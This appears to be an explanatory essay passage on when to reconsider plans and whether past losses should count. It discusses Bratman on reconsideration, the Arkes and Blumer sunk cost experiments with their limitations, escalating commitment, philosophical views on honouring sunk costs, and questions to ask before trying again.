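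The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people usually achieve more, alone and together, if they reconsider a settled plan only when they meet a significant problem. Reconsidering takes time, and other people may be relying on the plan.

Suppose a vending machine works four times in five. Someone who rethinks their plan after every loss will do so needlessly on one purchase in five, while someone who waits for three losses in a row will do so only about once in 155 purchases. If the machine breaks for good and each purchase costs 3, the person who waits loses 9 before rethinking, and the other loses 3. Waiting is therefore sensible for someone who uses the machine often and finds it a nuisance to stop and think, but not if each attempt is very expensive.

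According to Morton and Paul, Bratman thought we should reconsider a plan when the world turns out to differ in a relevant way from what we expected when we made it. He also favoured reconsidering from time to time, even without such a difference, when the stakes are high and we have an easy opportunity to think calmly. Morton and Paul add that refusing to look at new evidence would leave a person unable to tell a reasonable risk from stubbornness. Even with Bratman's advice about when to reconsider, we still need to decide what to conclude from the failures.

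### Should past losses count?

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that someone has spent and can't get back. If the thirsty person has lost five coins, those coins are gone whether or not they pay again, so they don't appear in the formula for the pull of paying. The losses still matter as evidence that the machine doesn't work. Even so, people often treat what they have spent as a reason to continue.

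Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested the sunk cost effect at a university theatre. They randomly assigned the first 60 season-ticket buyers to one of three prices, then counted how many tickets each person used. They left out six people who had bought as couples.

| Price paid | People | Average tickets used, first five plays | Average tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
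| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

Once they had their tickets, all three groups had the same reasons to go to a play. Yet those who paid full price used more tickets in the first half of the season. In the second half, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

This famous result is weaker than it looks. The differences in the first half were statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. Also, people who saved $7 went about as often as people who saved $2, even though they had much less money to feel bad about wasting.

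Arkes and Blumer's questionnaires gave larger effects. They asked students to imagine running an airline company whose rival had just started selling a better plane. When the company had already spent $10 million and its own plane was 90% complete, 41 of 48 students chose to pay for the last 10%. When the company had not yet started, only 10 of 60 chose to spend $1 million on such a plane. In another experiment, students put the finished plane's chance of financial success at 41% if the company had already invested, and 34% if it hadn't. Past spending may therefore make people more confident in a means, even when the money has achieved nothing. Arkes and Blumer couldn't tell whether this confidence made people continue or whether deciding to continue made them confident.

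The management researchers Donald Conlon and Howard Garland later noticed a problem with studies like this one. The company that had spent more was also much closer to finishing, so people may have wanted to complete the plane regardless of what it had cost. The ticket experiment avoids this problem, but its groups were small. Olivola (2018) planned for at least 150 people per condition in each of eight later experiments, and notes that this is several times more than in earlier studies, including Arkes and Blumer's.

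Some people may also continue because they don't want to admit a mistake. In 1976 Barry Staw found that business students who felt responsible for a decision that had lost money went on to invest more in the same option than students whose decision had succeeded. Psychologists call this escalating commitment. If failure simply weakened the belief that a means works, we would expect them to invest less. But later studies had mixed results on the role of responsibility. One found that people who had to answer for their decisions were less influenced by sunk costs, and Arkes and Blumer found no consistent difference between people's own decisions and other people's.

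### Can it be rational to honour a past cost?

The philosopher Thomas Kelly argues in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004) that past sacrifices can sometimes be a reason to keep trying. We can't change what happened, but we may be able to change what it means. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes an example in which people have made great sacrifices for a valuable goal, and someone else wants to keep those sacrifices from being in vain. If that person achieves the goal, the sacrifices will have contributed to something.

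Antti Kauppinen makes a similar point in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* (2020), but he still holds that it is irrational to care about sunk costs. He says that a past investment isn't a sunk cost if we can still change its significance. The two philosophers therefore disagree partly about what to call such cases.

A concern for the past can add to the value of success, but it doesn't make success more likely. Suppose a research team values a new treatment at 10, the remaining work costs 3, and the chance of success is 0.225. Continuing is worth 0.225 × 10 − 3 = −0.75. Now suppose a colleague gave her life to the project, and the team values making her work count at another 5, which it gains only if the project succeeds. Continuing is then worth 0.225 × 15 − 3 = 0.38. But if the chance of success falls to 0.1, continuing is worth 0.1 × 15 − 3 = −1.5, and the team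 should stop.

The same reasoning can be dangerous when each attempt requires new sacrifices. Arkes and Blumer mention that some people argued against ending the Vietnam War before victory because doing so would waste the lives already lost. If the fighting continued without victory, more people would die, and the same argument for continuing would seem even stronger.

A tendency to honour sunk costs can also be useful. The Prindle Institute (2022) gives the example of someone who buys a concert ticket on Friday because they know that having paid will make them go on Saturday. They can also show the ticket to a friend who doubts they will turn up. These are reasons to spend money in advance, but they don't help someone who has already lost it in a machine.

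### What to ask before trying again

An agent considering another attempt can start by asking what has changed since the last one. If nothing has, and the cause of the failure is likely to last, the next attempt will probably fail too, as when someone puts the same coin back in the same slot. Marušić thinks grit itself involves responding creatively to failure. For example, a novelist who rewrites her opening chapter after ten rejections is testing something new.

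They should also decide what result would count against the means, preferably before they try, because they don't yet have a loss to explain away. The person with 20 later purchases could decide to stop after two more losses. If no result would make them stop, they can't justify the attempt by what they would learn from it.

An agent can learn more from some attempts than from others, so trying the coin in another machine may be better than paying again at this one. An agent can also learn from stopping. *Giving Up* (2026) argues that people learn about their abilities, passions and the goals that suit them by trying, failing and abandoning goals, and that they couldn't learn all of this by reflection alone.

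Finally, they can ask what else would serve the end. A person who wants a drink could go to a shop, and a student who wants to do research might not need a doctorate. If nothing else would serve the end, they may have to choose between a poor means and giving up the end. Nautilus' *The Surprising Benefits of Giving Up* (2025) reports on a review of more than 230 studies on adjusting goals. Negative feedback was among the factors most strongly linked to letting a goal go, and people who let goals go tended to have less stress, anxiety and depression. Those who took up new goals tended to function better socially and physically. These links don't prove that quitting made anyone healthier, since people who feel well may find it easier to change goals.
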